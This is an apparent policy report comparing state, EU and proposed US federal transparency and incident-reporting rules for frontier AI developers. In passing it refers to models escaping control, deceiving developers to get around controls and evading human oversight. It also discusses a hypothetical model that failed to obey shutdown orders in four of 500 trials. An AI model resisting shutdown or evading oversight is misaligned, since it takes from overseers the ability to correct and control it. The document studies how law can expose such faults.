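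All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They concern catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. This includes only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

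A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and, when it releases a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send state officials summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers whose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the code, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market.

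| Law | When it applies | Who must hear about a serious incident, and how soon | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
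| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | The state emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Since August 2025 | AI Office, "without undue delay" under the Act and within 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

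The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The range of deadlines under the EU code comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also reports that developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

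In New York and Illinois, the deadline for reporting a safety incident runs from when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. This is close to the idea that risk knowledge includes what a company has good reason to believe, and it leaves less room for delay than California's deadline, which runs from discovery.

None of the state laws would reliably reveal the shutdown fault. Under these laws, an event counts as a critical safety incident mainly if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The developer might disclose the fault in the summary it publishes when it releases the model. But it could truthfully report that the model obeyed shutdown orders in 99.2 percent of 500 trials, without mentioning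 that nobody knew how to fix the four failures. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not count as an incident either, since it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

Timing is another weakness. A developer complies if it publishes the summary on the day it releases the model, which gives a legislature no chance to act first. The states also define deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a company never has to publish a report on a model it shelves or keeps for itself. At most, officials receive a confidential summary about the model's internal use.

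Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. But the audit covers only whether the developer complied with its own framework and the law's publication rules, not whether the risk the developer accepted was reasonable. The developer then publishes a redacted copy, and even state officials are entitled only to that copy.

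The state fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026. An EU fine could be far larger, since 3 percent of a €20 billion turnover is €600 million.

The EU code also requires signatories to report some information that the states do not require. They must justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable and estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk. They send this to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. *Article 55* of the Act also requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

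| Kind of knowledge | Decision it serves | Who should receive it | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Whether to license, delay or restrict a model | Public: what the model can do. Officials and evaluators: methods | Public summaries at release in the three states, and an earlier report to EU officials |
| Incidents and near misses | Whether voluntary safeguards are enough | Public: a short account. Officials: technical details | Confidential reports of serious incidents, but few near misses |
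| Internal use of unreleased models | Whether rules should start before release | Public: main uses and human checks. Officials: security details | Confidential summaries in the three states |
| AI's share of the firm's research | How soon to act | Public: a standard measure. Officials: the data behind it | No figure required, though EU reports describe a model's use in developing others |
| Accepted risk and the reasons for it | Whether the community accepts it too | Public | Capability thresholds in the states, and fuller reasons to EU officials |
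| Internal dissent | How far to trust the developer's assessment | Public: the disagreement, without names | No duty on the company to report it |
| Forecasts | When to prepare | Public: a range. Officials: the plans behind it | Some estimates to EU officials |
| Safety spending | Whether to set a minimum | Public | Nothing |
| Shelved models | Whether similar models need limits | Public: the reason. Officials: test results | No public report |

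The laws cover dissent mainly by protecting employees. California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to officials or to someone in the company with authority over the problem. These provisions do not protect an employee who tells a newspaper, and the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

New York could fill some of the gaps without a new statute, because its law lets the new office consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Rules on forecasts and dissent would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

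### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

CNA describes a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm. The bill would come much closer than the state laws to covering the shutdown fault.

According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The revised bill would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, so the stronger version may have less support.

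A bipartisan group of senators, led by Chris Coons and Katie Britt, introduced a transparency bill in September. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). If the bill defined the disclosure duty by what consumers need, it could leave out internal models that nobody can buy.

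Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. These reviews would improve on the Illinois audit by covering the models as well as the company's compliance. But the draft would override some state disclosure laws, so its value depends partly on how much the federal reports would contain.

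On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company find its own faults, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If the auditor reports only to the board, the public also learns nothing from the audit.

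### What developers disclose now

Developers already publish some of this knowledge. Anthropic has said staff using its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Charnock and colleagues cite both statements but found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. When a company publishes less, voters therefore can't tell whether it has automated less of its work or is just less open about it.

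The frameworks assessed by Stelling and colleagues have a similar problem. Many let a company decide "as appropriate" whether to take important steps, such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of what the typical framework lacks is already promised by at least one developer. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

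Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop does not show that every developer became more secretive. The index also covers many things other than risks, such as the sources of training data, so a developer could score well while hiding a shutdown fault.

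### Should disclosure stop at officials?

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The legislature acknowledged that SB 53 imposes "a limitation on the public's right of access" to government records, but said that publishing these documents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

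There is a good case for confidentiality. Officials can act on a confidential report at once, while attackers learn nothing from it. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator than in public. Aviation offers some evidence for this. Since 1976, pilots and others have reported safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system run by NASA, and the promise of anonymity has helped produce a very large number of reports.

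But NASA removes the names and then publishes accounts of individual events, which anyone can study. The three states promise the public only yearly agency reports of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If such a report recorded three serious incidents, voters could not tell whether all three happened at one company, which may need closer supervision, or at three different companies, which would suggest a problem with the technology. The pilots who report to NASA are also individuals who might lose their jobs, while a frontier AI developer is a powerful company whose conduct the public is deciding about.

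The democratic objection to informing only officials is that voters then cannot hold them to account. In California, even legislators might not find out what the Office of Emergency Services knew, because the law allows but does not require the office and the attorney general to pass incident reports on to them.

Part of the remedy is a public register. Within a month of receiving a confidential report, the agency would publish the developer's name, the kind of danger, roughly how serious it was, and what officials had done about it. A bipartisan committee would automatically receive the full report and have expert staff to read it. The rest of the report would become public after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer found that it was still dangerous to release.

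If the register names developers, a company that expects bad publicity may not look as hard for incidents. The register should therefore also record how much testing and monitoring each developer does. In rare cases, even naming the kind of danger would help an attacker. The agency could then publish only that it was withholding a report, and the reviewer would have to confirm that a fuller entry would be dangerous.
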